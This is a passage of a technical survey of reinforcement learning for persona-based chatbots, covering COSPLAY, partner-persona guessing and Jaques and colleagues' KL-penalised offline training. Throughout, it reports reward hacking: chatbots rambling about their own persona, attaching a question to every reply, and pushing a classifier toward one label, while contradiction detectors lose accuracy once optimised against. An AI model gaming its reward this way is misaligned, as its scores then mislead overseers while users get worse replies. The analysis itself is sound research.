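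In the automatic evaluation, which also uses an NLI classifier, the share of consistent replies rose by 3.67 percentage points according to the paper's results table, though its text gives the gain as 3.41. The human judges also found an improvement, and a larger one. A model that had learned to exploit a classifier would be expected to show a large gain on the classifier's measure and little or none with people, so this result is fairly reassuring about the complete reward.

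The contradiction rates are not reassuring. The classifier found 1.82% before training and 1.75% after. The human judges, working on a different and much smaller sample, found 17.7% and 14.0%, which is eight to ten times as high.

Mesgar and colleagues' classifier already disagreed with people about the supervised model, so reinforcement learning did not cause this gap. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, by contrast, the gap widened after they used a contradiction detector to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies. Before this selection, the detector flagged 29.0% of the replies and people flagged 31.8%. Afterwards, the detector flagged 1.1% and people still flagged 25.6%. The detector was no longer a reliable measure because they had used it to select the replies.

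Part of the difference may come from how contradictions are counted. Song and colleagues labeled whole replies, so a reply that contradicted one of five facts counted as contradictory. If researchers instead label each pair of a reply and a fact, the same reply counts as only one contradiction in five pairs. But even multiplied by five, the classifier's rates would be about 9%, well below the human figures.

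The labels in Dialogue NLI probably explain more. About 71% of its 110,110 contradictory training pairs come from changing a value, and a contradictory pair can match an utterance with a persona fact only if a program had linked the utterance to some fact. When the program found no link, Welleck and colleagues assumed that the utterance was neutral, and they labelled 50,000 training pairs this way. If a man who plans to divorce says that he and his wife have never been happier, the program might well find no link, and the classifier would then learn that such remarks are neutral. The dataset also leaves out contradictions that take more than two sentences to establish. For example, "i live with my parents" and "my parents live in ohio" together contradict "i live in texas", but neither does so alone.

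Detectors do have blind spots of this kind, but they have been smaller elsewhere. When Nie and colleagues ran a detector trained on Dialogue NLI over the chatbots' side of 764 conversations with people, it caught 65% of the contradictions that people had marked. Missing a third of the contradictions would not produce a tenfold gap. The two tasks differ, though, because those chatbots had contradicted their own earlier remarks rather than a written persona. Mesgar and colleagues' judges may also have applied a stricter standard than the people who labelled Dialogue NLI, or by chance received a sample with unusually many contradictions.

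Whatever its cause, the gap affects what the reward could teach. The consistency term can discourage a contradiction only if the classifier assigns it a substantial contradiction probability. If the classifier recognised contradictions in fewer than 2% of replies, training rarely penalised contradiction and often rewarded entailment. That would explain why the chatbot learned to talk about itself more but replaced many of its old contradictions with new ones.

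## Rewards that take in the partner's persona, 2021 to 2022

Mesgar and colleagues' chatbot improved mostly by talking about itself more. In 2022, Xu and colleagues argued that chatbots in general had become more egocentric as researchers put more effort into making them agree with their personas. In one of their examples, the chatbot's persona loves singing, and a user asks what its family is like. One earlier model answers "They are okey, but I like to sing in the park". Another answers "They like sing songs", which attributes the chatbot's own hobby to its relatives. When the user says he likes music too and plays the guitar, the earlier models reply "I love to sing songs" and "I have a friend". Xu and colleagues' own system, COSPLAY, asks "Do you play in a band?"

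COSPLAY's answer about the family also mentions the singing: "My parents are very nice, but they do not like my singing." And the chatbots in Song and colleagues' tests stated persona facts much less often than people did. So the complaint can't simply be that chatbots mention their personas too often. A chatbot that rarely mentions its persona can still seem self-absorbed if it talks about itself at the wrong moments.

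### How far persona training is to blame

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Partner Matters!*, that a model which reads only its own persona gives too much weight to replies about itself. To see how much each persona matters, they had a BERT model pick the human's reply from a list using one persona and none of the conversation. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with the speaker's own persona and 20.6% with the partner's, compared with 5% for guessing, so replies do depend on the partner's persona, but much less than on the speaker's own.

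A model trained only to imitate could also learn egocentrism, because the crowdworkers in PersonaChat were sometimes egocentric. In a conversation that Gu and colleagues reprint, one worker is craving cake, and the other answers, "Why does that matter any? I went outdoors to play frisbee."

Better evidence came later, from large language models. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) examined replies to messages whose topic matched nothing in the chatbot's persona. Giving four models the whole persona instead of none raised a measure of persona overuse from 0.60 to 0.90 and a consistency score based on Dialogue NLI from 0.11 to 0.92. Nobody had trained these models on a persona reward, so overuse can arise without one. But Song and colleagues and Mesgar and colleagues had used consistency scores of this kind as rewards,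 and these scores are highest where persona talk is most out of place.

### Personas as sets of words

Xu and colleagues wanted a reward that depended on both personas. They reduced each persona and each conversation to a set of concepts. To do this, they dropped function words, reduced the remaining words to their base form ("dogs" to "dog"), and kept those on a list of 2,600 content words from ConceptNet, a large graph of general knowledge that links related words. The distance between two concepts is the length of the shortest path between them, counting the weight of each link.

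COSPLAY uses the partner's persona only to compute the reward. It generates responses from its own persona and the conversation, and a copying component can insert words from a set of 250 concepts related to its own persona or to the partner's last message.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Xu and colleagues borrowed P2 Bot's method of holding short practice conversations with a frozen partner. The program scores each of the learner's replies by the conversation it leads to, so a question can earn a reward through the answer it gets, as in P2 Bot.

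### Rambling, and a coherence score to stop it

The reward began as a recall score. With $S$ for the learner's concepts, $P$ for the partner's and $F$ for those of the future conversation, it is the share of all persona concepts that come up:

$$S_{\text{rec}} = \frac{|F \cap (S \cup P)|}{|S \cup P|}$$

The program also treats a persona concept as covered if the conversation contains a concept within a distance of 0.2 of it. Personas are so short that many relevant remarks would otherwise receive no reward.

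The model learned to ignore what its partner said and ramble about its own persona, which Xu and colleagues called "a bad way to get a big reward". They had expected it to learn to draw its partner out.

This is unsurprising given the formula. If each persona contributes five concepts, a reply that recites the learner's whole persona covers five of the ten at once, whereas a question may bring out one or two of the partner's, and only if the partner answers it. The partner is also a persona chatbot and will probably mention some of its own facts unprompted. Bao and colleagues' coverage reward had the same gap, but they froze their generator, whereas Xu and colleagues trained theirs.

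Their remedy was a coherence score $S_{\text{coh}}$. A classifier estimates how likely the reply is to follow the conversation so far, and how likely the partner's next utterance is to follow the reply. The score is the mean of the two log probabilities. Half recall and half coherence make up the Mutual Benefit Reward:

$$R_{\text{mut}} = 0.5\,S_{\text{rec}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{coh}}$$

A reply that lists hobbies now scores badly after a question about work. A reply that asks a question scores well on both halves of the reward, because it fits the conversation and prompts the partner to reveal something. Xu and colleagues report that the model then changed as they intended, but they give no figures or sample replies from the rambling version.

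The reward set no limit on curiosity, so longer training led the model to ask a question in nearly every reply. Xu and colleagues stopped training when F1, which measures word overlap, began to fall, so the model's final level of curiosity depended on that score.

### Common ground as a triangle

COSPLAY's other new term, the Common Ground Reward, favours conversations that stay close to both personas:

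$$R_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{\text{Dist}(F,S) + \text{Dist}(F,P)}$$

The distance between two sets is the average distance between their members. Xu and colleagues picture $F$, $S$ and $P$ as the corners of a triangle. The side between the personas is fixed, and the other two sides together are always at least as long as it. Training shortens those two sides by moving the conversation towards the line between the personas.

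Suppose one speaker's only concept is "sing", the other's is "guitar", and the two are 2 apart, with "music" halfway. The other distances are made up:

| Topic of the conversation | Distance to "sing" | Distance to "guitar" | $R_{\text{com}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Music | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Singing and nothing else | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

The reward discourages talk about the weather, but it does not distinguish a conversation about a shared interest from a monologue about singing. This is because every point on the line between the two personas has the same total distance to them, including the end where the learner talks only about itself.

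Real personas have several concepts each, and averaging over them makes an exact tie unlikely. But the total is an average over the concepts in the conversation, so the highest-scoring conversation would contain only the one concept nearest to both personas, and any further concept could only lower the reward. The recall score offsets this because it rises with the number of concepts covered. Xu and colleagues used both, together with a fluency score from a language model, and did not report a run with the Common Ground Reward alone.

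The two rewards, like Bao and colleagues' keyword matching, cannot distinguish a persona fact from its denial. Splitting phrases into words also causes errors. In one conversation, COSPLAY took "watching" from a persona fact about bird watching and generated "I'm watching TV".

### Whether COSPLAY was less egocentric

Xu and colleagues added the rewards one after another and compared the replies with the human ones.

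| Version | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without concept copying | 19.09 | 0.89 |
| Supervised | 19.25 | 0.94 |
| + fluency | 19.28 | 0.95 |
| + Mutual Benefit Reward | 19.58 | 1.04 |
| + Common Ground Reward | 20.16 | 1.10 |

The Common Ground Reward added most to F1 and the Mutual Benefit Reward most to BLEU, though the paper's text reverses these two results. The total gain in F1, 0.91 points, is about the size of P2 Bot's and calls for the same caution, because a fixed nonsense reply scores even higher. With the revised personas, P2 Bot still had the higher F1, 19.08 against 18.79.

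Three crowdworkers also rated 384 replies from each system on scales from 1 to 5.

| System | Fluency | Engagement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransferTransfo | 4.43 | 3.64 | 3.83 |
| P2 Bot | 4.57 | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| COSPLAY | 4.52 | 4.35 | 4.37 |

COSPLAY's clearest lead is in engagement, but raters could give a reply a 5 for engagement only if the conversation revolved around common ground, and a 5 for consistency only if the reply took the partner's persona into account. Like P2 Bot's raters, they were therefore partly scoring what the rewards had trained. Their ratings do confirm that people could recognise the behaviour, which an automatic score would not show.

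The experiment does not count egocentric replies. Xu and colleagues compare one simulated conversation before reinforcement learning with one after it, colouring the words that refer to each speaker, and the colours look more balanced afterwards. Counting these words over a few hundred conversations would have been easy, though deciding which persona mentions are inappropriate is harder. Shin and colleagues built a score for this in 2026, but its correlation with human judgements was only 0.09.

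Later work gives some support to the idea that taking the partner into account during training makes a model talk less about itself. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) trained a language model on film dialogue and counted how often a character's lines shared a rare word with that character's biography. This happened in 3.8% of conversations when the model had trained without the other character's biography and in 3.0% when it had trained with it. Revealing the other biography only when the model was in use had a less consistent effect. Similarly, Shin and colleagues found that putting the partner's persona in the prompt did not stop language models from overusing their own. The drop from 3.8% to 3.0% is small, however, compared with the 41% for a model not trained on the film dialogue, and the figure for human dialogue was 5.8%.

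### Guessing who the partner is

COSPLAY's training requires a partner whose persona is known, but real users don't supply one. In *Partner Personas Generation for Diverse Dialogue Generation*, Lu, Lam and colleagues (2021) had the chatbot predict the partner's persona. One model takes the conversation and the chatbot's own persona and generates a complete persona for the partner. A second model takes the same inputs plus the predicted persona and generates the reply. Both models first learn from PersonaChat by supervised training, during which the reply model receives the partner's true persona. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the two models together.

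The reward comes from a classifier that labels a persona and a reply as relevant to each other or not. Lu and colleagues call it a critic, but unlike Mesgar and colleagues' critic, it does not predict rewards. If it labels the guessed persona and the reply as relevant, both models receive +1; otherwise, both receive −1.

The revised paper, *Partner Personas Generation for Dialogue Response Generation* (Lu, Lam and colleagues, 2022), built both models on DialoGPT, a language model pretrained on conversations. ROUGE-L, in the last column, measures the longest sequence of words that the model's reply and the human's reply share in the same order, allowing gaps.

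| Partner persona given to the reply model | Perplexity | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.70 | 0.75 | 16.87 |
| True persona | 14.00 | 0.81 | 17.52 |
| Guess, supervised training only | 13.91 | 0.81 | 17.40 |
| Guess, reward trains the guessing model | 13.80 | 0.83 | 17.42 |
| Guess, reward trains the reply model | 13.17 | 0.84 | 17.36 |
| Guess, reward trains both | 13.05 | 1.09 | 18.11 |

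The complete system beat the version that knew the partner's true persona. Annotators also preferred its replies in 58% to 60% of comparisons, depending on the question. In the 2021 version, which used GPT-2 and a smaller sample, the figures were 69% to 80%.

These gains are a poor measure of the quality of the guesses. Most of the fall in perplexity occurred even when the guessing model was frozen and its guesses could not improve. The reply model had been trained on true personas, so perplexity may have fallen just because the model adapted to guessed ones. The gain in BLEU, however, required training both models. Multiplying the reward by ten slightly worsened the results, and raising it further damaged the replies.

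### A relevant guess need not be a true one

Suppose the guess is "i have two dogs" and the reply is "i love dogs, what are yours called?" The critic would reward this pair because the two are relevant to each other, even if the partner has a cat instead. Its input includes neither the conversation nor the partner's true persona.

Lu and colleagues accepted this on purpose. They wanted to reward good guesses and replies that differed from the recorded ones, and they describe some of the additions as reasonable imagination. When a partner proposed a shopping trip, the model guessed "I love to shop. I drive BMW", although the true persona does not mention a BMW, and ended its reply with "I am a bit envious". For a carpenter who plays poker and has a wife and three children, it guessed a married financial analyst who goes to the casino.

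Annotators preferred the guessed personas to the true ones for coherence (59%) and interest (61%), but they were not asked which persona fitted the partner. The guessing model became better at predicting the true personas during reinforcement learning, which is slight evidence that its guesses got closer to the truth.

A partly false guess about the partner's persona can help more than the true persona, probably because the guess stays closer to the current subject. A true persona is a list of unrelated facts, most of them useless for the next reply. Lu and colleagues found that their comparison model did worse with the whole true persona than with the three most relevant facts.

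The critic's training also doesn't match its use. Lu and colleagues trained it on replies paired with the *replier's own* persona, and on mismatched pairs made by swapping. They had tried the partner's persona, but accuracy fell from 75% to about 60% because people say little about their partners. During reinforcement learning, though, the critic judges the chatbot's reply against the *partner's* guessed persona. Because it was trained to recognise people talking about themselves, it should favour replies in which the chatbot speaks as if the partner's persona were its own.

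Several of the published examples look like this:

| Guess about the partner | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|
| "I like to cook with the food I grow in my garden." | "I have a small garden in my home." |
| "I am an army ranger." | "I am a general in the army." |
| "I have a dog and two cats." | "I have a dog and a cat." |

The chatbot's own personas are not shown with these replies, so some of the claims may be true of them. But in the last case, the model with the true partner persona answered only "I have a dog", and Lu and colleagues attribute the added cat to the guessed persona. The partner had just claimed to own eight dogs, seven cats and 17 birds. The system was meant to make the chatbot attend to its partner, but it seems to have taught the chatbot to copy the partner at least sometimes. Running the critic on such replies with and without the borrowed facts would show whether the reward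 was responsible.

### What counts as modelling the partner

The word "partner" covers quite different things in these designs:

| System | What the reward measures about the partner | Where training uses the partner's true persona | How to score well without understanding the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 Bot | Whether the partner's words fit the partner's persona | In the reward | Ask again about something already answered |
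| COSPLAY | How much of the partner's persona comes up, and how close the conversation stays to it | In the reward | Attach a question to every reply |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether the reply is relevant to a guessed persona | In supervised training only | Guess wrongly and reply to match |

P2 Bot and COSPLAY do not output an explicit description of the partner's persona, so there is nothing to check for accuracy. Lu and colleagues' system does output one, and PersonaChat provides the partner's actual persona, but the reward does not compare the two.

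Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, compared training on two rewards separately and together. Their language model predicts a simulated user's profile at every turn. One reward is the F1 score between the predicted facts and the true ones, and the other is a second language model's judgment of whether the reply suits the predicted profile. The model scored 73.4 for how well its replies suited the user when trained on both rewards, 66.2 when trained only on the second, and 45.5 when trained only on the first. Rewarding accurate predictions therefore helped, but the model did fairly well without that reward, presumably because a capable language model's predictions are seldom far off.

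An unchecked belief can do more harm when the model can influence the partner. In one of their experiments with simulated students, Wan and colleagues rewarded the teaching model for making a classifier confident about the student's learning style, whether or not the classifier was right. The model did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. Wan and colleagues think it was pushing the classifier toward the same label for every student. In a sample conversation, the student asks for stories, but the model insists on hands-on work.

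## Rewards from human reactions and a penalty for drifting, 2019 to 2020

The persona systems took their reward from classifiers and word lists, and people judged only the finished chatbot. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, instead took most of their reward from how people had reacted to chatbots in real conversations. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment with more data and a revised reward. The chatbots in both papers had no persona. Both papers also penalized the chatbot for drifting from the model it started as, which none of the persona systems had done.

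### Turning reactions into numbers

The researchers, based mainly at MIT, put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded people's conversations with them. The 2019 chatbots learned from 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, and the 2020 chatbots from 45,179. People could vote individual replies up or down but seldom did, so the researchers looked for signs of enjoyment in the text.

| Signal | How the program scores it | Weight, 2019 | Weight, 2020 |
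|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | A network predicts which of 64 emojis suit the user's answer; happier emojis score higher | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the user's happiest point came after the unhappiest | 0.14 | – |
| Laughter | How often the user writes "ha" (in 2020, also "lol") | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | 0.15 | – |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.12 | – |
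| Similar meaning | Closeness of the reply to the user's message | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Shared words | Word overlap with the user's message | – | 0.15 |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot's sentiment | The emoji score of the chatbot's own reply | – | 0.10 |
| Little repetition | Few repeated words, within a reply and across the conversation | – | 0.15 each |

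For the 2020 reward, the researchers compared about 30 candidate signals with the votes and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies, which ruled out conversation length. Signals that depend on what the user does after the reply fell from 70% of the reward's weight in 2019 to 20% in 2020, and a chatbot can earn the other 80% through its own choice of words.

*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead used a predictor of the user's sentiment as the reward. A predictor can score any new reply, even one that has no recorded reaction because no person has read it.

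### Why recorded conversations mislead a learner

Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a fixed set of recorded conversations. Researchers can remove abusive messages and test the chatbot before anyone else talks to it. They can also invent a new reward later and compute it for the old conversations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, points out that learning live from people would be tedious because an untrained model talks mostly nonsense.

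The policy gradient in its usual form needs replies sampled from the current model, and the recorded replies came from dozens of others. Jaques and colleagues therefore used Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of adding word $a$ to conversation $s$. (Shea and Yu later trained offline on persona labels with a corrected policy gradient.) Each prediction moves towards a target:

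$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the conversation after the new word, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.5. When the word ends a reply, $s'$ also includes the person's answer, so credit for a happy answer passes back to the words that led to it.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum over all 20,000 words in the vocabulary, including those that no recorded chatbot ever used at that point, whose value the network can only guess. If every word were worth the same and the guesses had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 20,000 guesses would be about four standard deviations too high. The target uses that guess, so the network also overestimates the preceding word, and the error passes back through the reply in the same way.

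Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. A model that learns live would try the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but a model that learns from recordings has no way to test the word. In one of their experiments, two programs learned to control a simulated hopping robot from the same data, which one of them had produced by choosing the robot's movements. The other program did much worse in every trial.

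Jaques and colleagues' first remedy was to use pessimistic estimates. The program computes each future value five times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and uses the lowest result. The results vary most where data are scarce, so this lowers the estimates most for unfamiliar words.

### A charge for leaving the original model

The remedy that helped more came from an earlier project on generating melodies and molecules, which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) describe in *Sequence Tutor*. The program keeps a frozen copy of the supervised model and charges the trained model for moving away from it. If $p$ is the frozen model and $\pi$ the trained one, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

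$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\big]$$

It is zero when the two models agree. Training now aims for a high average reward, divided by a constant $c$, minus this distance. Both quantities are averages over what the trained model writes, so they combine into one modified reward for each word:

$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

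The term $\log p$ penalizes words that are unlikely under the original model. The term $-\log \pi$ rewards the trained model for spreading probability across several words. Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 2 for their chatbots; a larger value would give the penalty more influence.

The effect is easier to see if we treat a whole reply $x$ as one choice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a paper about the same penalty in RLHF, give the policy that maximises the modified reward:

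$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/c}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r/c + \log p = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, so the average modified reward equals $\log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a user says they had a good day, and there are three possible replies. The numbers are made up. The last two columns give each reply's share of the three replies' combined probability.

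| Reply | Reward | Original probability | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where did you say to me? what do you want?" | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| "that's good" | 2 | 0.05 | 62.4% | 37.8% |
| "i'm so happy for you!" | 4 | 0.03 | 37.5% | 61.6% |

Without the penalty, the best policy would give the garbled question every time. With the penalty, the ordinary "that's good" is 68 times as likely as the garbled question, even though its reward is only a third as high. The garbled question would become more likely than "that's good" if its reward exceeded 14.4. Among replies that the original model might plausibly have given, the reward has more influence, and the cheerful one becomes the most likely.

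### What the chatbots wrote and how people rated them

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the full 30 words and punctuation marks allowed per reply. When greeted with "hey, what's up?", it began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". In its next turn it asked "where did you say to me?" and then wrote fragments about wanting to talk.

The versions with the penalty wrote recognisable English and became very friendly. The 2019 version answered the same greeting by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". The 2020 version wished the user a great day and, when thanked, said it was "so excited to meet new people". These replies are fluent but don't follow very well from what the user said.

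In 2019, 90 crowdworkers chatted with the models for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings. In 2020, 80 crowdworkers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so the totals below could range from 5 to 35. The two experiments started from different supervised models.

| Version | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
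|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning, no penalty, pessimistic estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| The same, with a softened maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The versions with the penalty scored significantly higher than those without it in both experiments. Pessimistic estimates alone made little difference. But every version scored below the supervised model it started from, and the penalty recovered less than half of the drop in score caused by reinforcement learning. The 2019 paper mentions in a footnote that training did not improve the quality ratings, and the supervised model's score appears only in the 2020 paper. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty limits the damage from reinforcement learning, but they provide no evidence that this training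 makes a chatbot better to talk to.

### Bad estimates and bad rewards

A chatbot can fail because it never receives the rewards predicted during training, or because it receives them without making people any better off. The chatbot trained without the penalty probably failed in both ways.

The model is reward hacking when it constantly asks questions. Any reply with a question word and a question mark earns the full question score, whatever the user thinks of the question. Better value estimates would not have prevented this and might have made it worse.

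The garbled, overlong replies are harder to explain as reward exploitation. Jaques and colleagues explain the length that way too, but no term in either reward directly favors longer replies from the chatbot. Overestimation is a more likely cause. If the network overestimates the value of every possible next word, it will always rate continuing above ending the reply. The 2020 paper uses the same conversation to illustrate overestimation. People's measured reactions to the 2020 version without the penalty were also about average, so its strange language did little to improve them.

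The penalty helps with both problems, but only when the bad behaviour is improbable under the original model. For example, in *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a molecule generator for several properties, including resemblance to known drugs. Even with the penalty, it came to favour simple molecules with many carbon atoms, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Simple molecules did well on the other parts of the reward, and the original model already gave carbon a high probability, so the penalty hardly discouraged them.

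In 2020, the version with the penalty and a softened maximum drew the most positive reactions, by the researchers' combined measure of sentiment, laughter and similar signals. It scored 0.25 standard deviations above average, while the supervised model scored 0.04 below. Yet people voted for the supervised model's replies more often and rated its conversations higher. Friendliness may have raised the chatbot's score without improving the conversation. Most people will say something nice back if a chatbot wishes them a great day, and the emoji network can't distinguish courtesy from enjoyment.

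The researchers also trained chatbots on one signal at a time, along with the penalty. Of the eight trained in 2020, the one rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the warmest reactions but had the lowest total rating, 12.05. The one rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest, 15.48. With 40 ratings per chatbot, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the pattern fits a reward that measures politeness better than quality.

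The researchers had some reason to trust signals like these. Several of them had also worked on *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), which combined sentiment and coherence into an automatic score for chatbots. The score's correlation with human ratings of quality was above 0.7. But a score can rank existing chatbots well and still be a poor target for training, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior those chatbots never showed.

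Avoiding repetition made up 30% of the 2020 reward, yet the chatbots repeated themselves more after reinforcement learning than before. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small and that the models settled on the few kinds of conversation that had scored well in it. If so, the models failed to earn available reward because of the data and the estimates learned from it. The other parts of the reward may also have outweighed the penalty on repetition.

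Korbak and colleagues add that reward maximisation reduces variety even when the reward and the estimates are perfect. If one reply scores slightly higher than all the others, the best policy without a penalty is to give only that reply.

### How the penalty differs from the anchors in persona systems

The persona researchers had other ways of keeping a chatbot's language close to human language. Song and colleagues' naturalness judge is the most similar to the KL penalty. For an ideal judge, the log odds that a human wrote reply $y$ are

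$$\log p_{\text{human}}(y) - \log p_{\text{generator}}(y)$$

This has the same form as the penalty, with human writers in place of the frozen model. For a reply that the generator overuses ninefold, like "i have two dogs" in the earlier example, the difference is −2.2, and a frozen model that matched the human frequency would give the same penalty. The judge has to estimate the ratio from examples and keep learning as the generator changes, which can make training unstable. The penalty needs only two probabilities that the models already compute, but it uses the frozen model, including its mistakes, as the standard for good language.

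The fluency scores that Liu, Mesgar, Xu and their colleagues used resemble the penalty without its $-\log \pi$ term. *Sequence Tutor* shows that rewarding $\log p$ alone leads to a policy that always makes the same choice, which in the table of three replies would be "i'm so happy for you!" The difference is greatest when there is no other reward. The best policy under the full penalty is then the original model, with all its variety, while the best policy under a fluency score is to always give the most predictable sentence. Mesgar and colleagues' fluency-only chatbot did stop talking about its persona. The language models behind Liu's and Mesgar's scores also take only the reply as input, whereas Jaques and colleagues' frozen model takes the conversation as well.

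Bao and colleagues' frozen generator is a stricter anchor, since the reward cannot change how the chatbot phrases a fact. It works because the policy makes only one choice per turn. Jaques and colleagues tested something similar at the level of single words, adapting a method by Fujimoto and colleagues: the frozen model proposes several words and the value network picks one. People rated its fluency at 1.49 out of 7 in 2020, lower than any other version. Every word was one that the frozen model had proposed, but choosing among them with bad estimates, again and again, still produced nonsense. (The adaptation left out one component of the original method, which may have hurt it.)

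The frozen partners in P2 Bot and COSPLAY keep the other speaker's English stable but, unlike the penalty for drifting, do not directly limit what the learner says.

In a persona system, the penalty would also preserve contradictions left by supervised training. In the example of the 40-year-old salesman, the model gives "40" a probability of 0.2, "forty" 0.3 and "50" 0.5. Suppose the correct words earn a reward of 0.7 and "50" earns −0.5. With $c$ at 2, even the best possible policy would produce "50" 35% of the time. Lowering $c$ to 0.5 would reduce this to 8%, but the garbled question in the earlier example would then become more likely than "that's good".

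## Learning from labelled conversations instead of live ones: Shea and Yu, 2023

Like Jaques and colleagues, Shea and Yu trained on recorded conversations, but their method did not have to estimate the value of words missing from the recordings. Each reply in their dataset has a fixed reward, +1 if it agrees with the persona and −1 if it contradicts it. They wanted to penalise contradictions while keeping training as computationally light as supervised learning. Each model took about 36 hours to train on two graphics cards, and no chatbot had to generate replies in the process.

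Shea and Yu started from the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Meta had already trained it on PersonaChat, among other datasets, and found that more training of this kind made it overfit. Even so, people had rated it less consistent than the original BlenderBot. They switched off its memory and internet search, which often made mistakes.

### Turning two datasets into 42,000 rewards

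The sentences in Dialogue NLI come from PersonaChat, so a program can trace a labelled utterance back to its conversation. Shea and Yu used pairs of an utterance and a persona fact. For each pair, they added the fact to the speaker's persona and used the utterance as the reply. The reward was +1 if the pair was labelled as entailment and −1 if it was labelled as a contradiction.

An added fact might clash with the rest of the persona, so Shea and Yu removed any existing fact whose triple shared an entity with the new one. They also used an NLI classifier to filter out pairs whose triples missed part of a longer fact, and they dropped the neutral pairs, which would have had a reward of zero. This left about 42,000 replies.

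In one example, the persona is a comedian born in London, whose partner says that television helps them forget their family. In the recorded reply, the comedian wishes for a big family and adds "i grew up in a very small town". This conflicts with the persona, so the reply's reward is −1. The same reply fits the conversation and might have received +1 with another persona. Because the reward depends on the persona as well as the reply, the model has to learn how the two relate.

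Welleck and colleagues produced the labels behind these rewards partly by automatic means, and the labels were not always reliable. Shea and Yu are therefore only partly right to call the rewards human-annotated and contrast them with a classifier's noisy scores. The more important difference is that each reward is attached to a recorded reply, so the chatbot could not stumble on new phrases that a classifier misjudges.

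Because people had written all the replies, Shea and Yu expected no incoherent output and left fluency out of the reward. This reasoning works for the good replies, which the model learns to imitate. But when training makes a bad reply less likely, other outputs become more likely, and the dataset does not determine which ones.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the danger by training a language model on a fixed set of its own solutions to school maths problems, with a reward of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the output was degenerate. The log probability of a bad solution can fall without limit, and each further fall still improves the objective that plain policy gradient optimises. Protecting a chatbot's language when training on recorded replies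 therefore also depends on how strongly training pushes against the bad ones.

### Correcting for replies the chatbot did not write

The policy gradient is an average over replies the chatbot would write, but the dataset contains replies that people wrote. Let $q(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the people behind the dataset would give reply $r$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the gradient into an average over their replies:

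$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid s)\,R(r,s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(r \mid s)}{q(r \mid s)}\,R(r,s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid s)\right]$$

This fraction is the importance weight. If people give a reply 10% of the time and the chatbot would give it 5% of the time, its weight is 0.5. The correction is exact on average, as long as people have some chance of giving any reply the chatbot might give.

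Weighting whole replies is also very noisy, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for its words. Ten words with a ratio of 1.5 each give a weight of 58, while ten with a ratio of two thirds give 0.02, so a few replies can dominate training. Shea and Yu therefore used only the ratio for the word being updated, as Pang and He had done in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). This is less noisy but biased, because it ignores how likely the chatbot was to write the preceding words.

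The remaining term, $q$, is unknown. Shea and Yu tried two ways of handling this. One was GOLD, Pang and He's method, which assumes that every recorded reply was equally likely. The denominator is then a constant that can be dropped, so the weight is the chatbot's own probability for the word.

The other was their own method, VaRMI, short for Variance-Reducing MLE-Initialized importance sampling, where "MLE" refers to supervised training. BlenderBot 3 had already learned to imitate replies like the good ones, so Shea and Yu assumed $p_\theta$ and $q$ were about equal for these and set the weight to 1. They kept GOLD's weight for bad replies.

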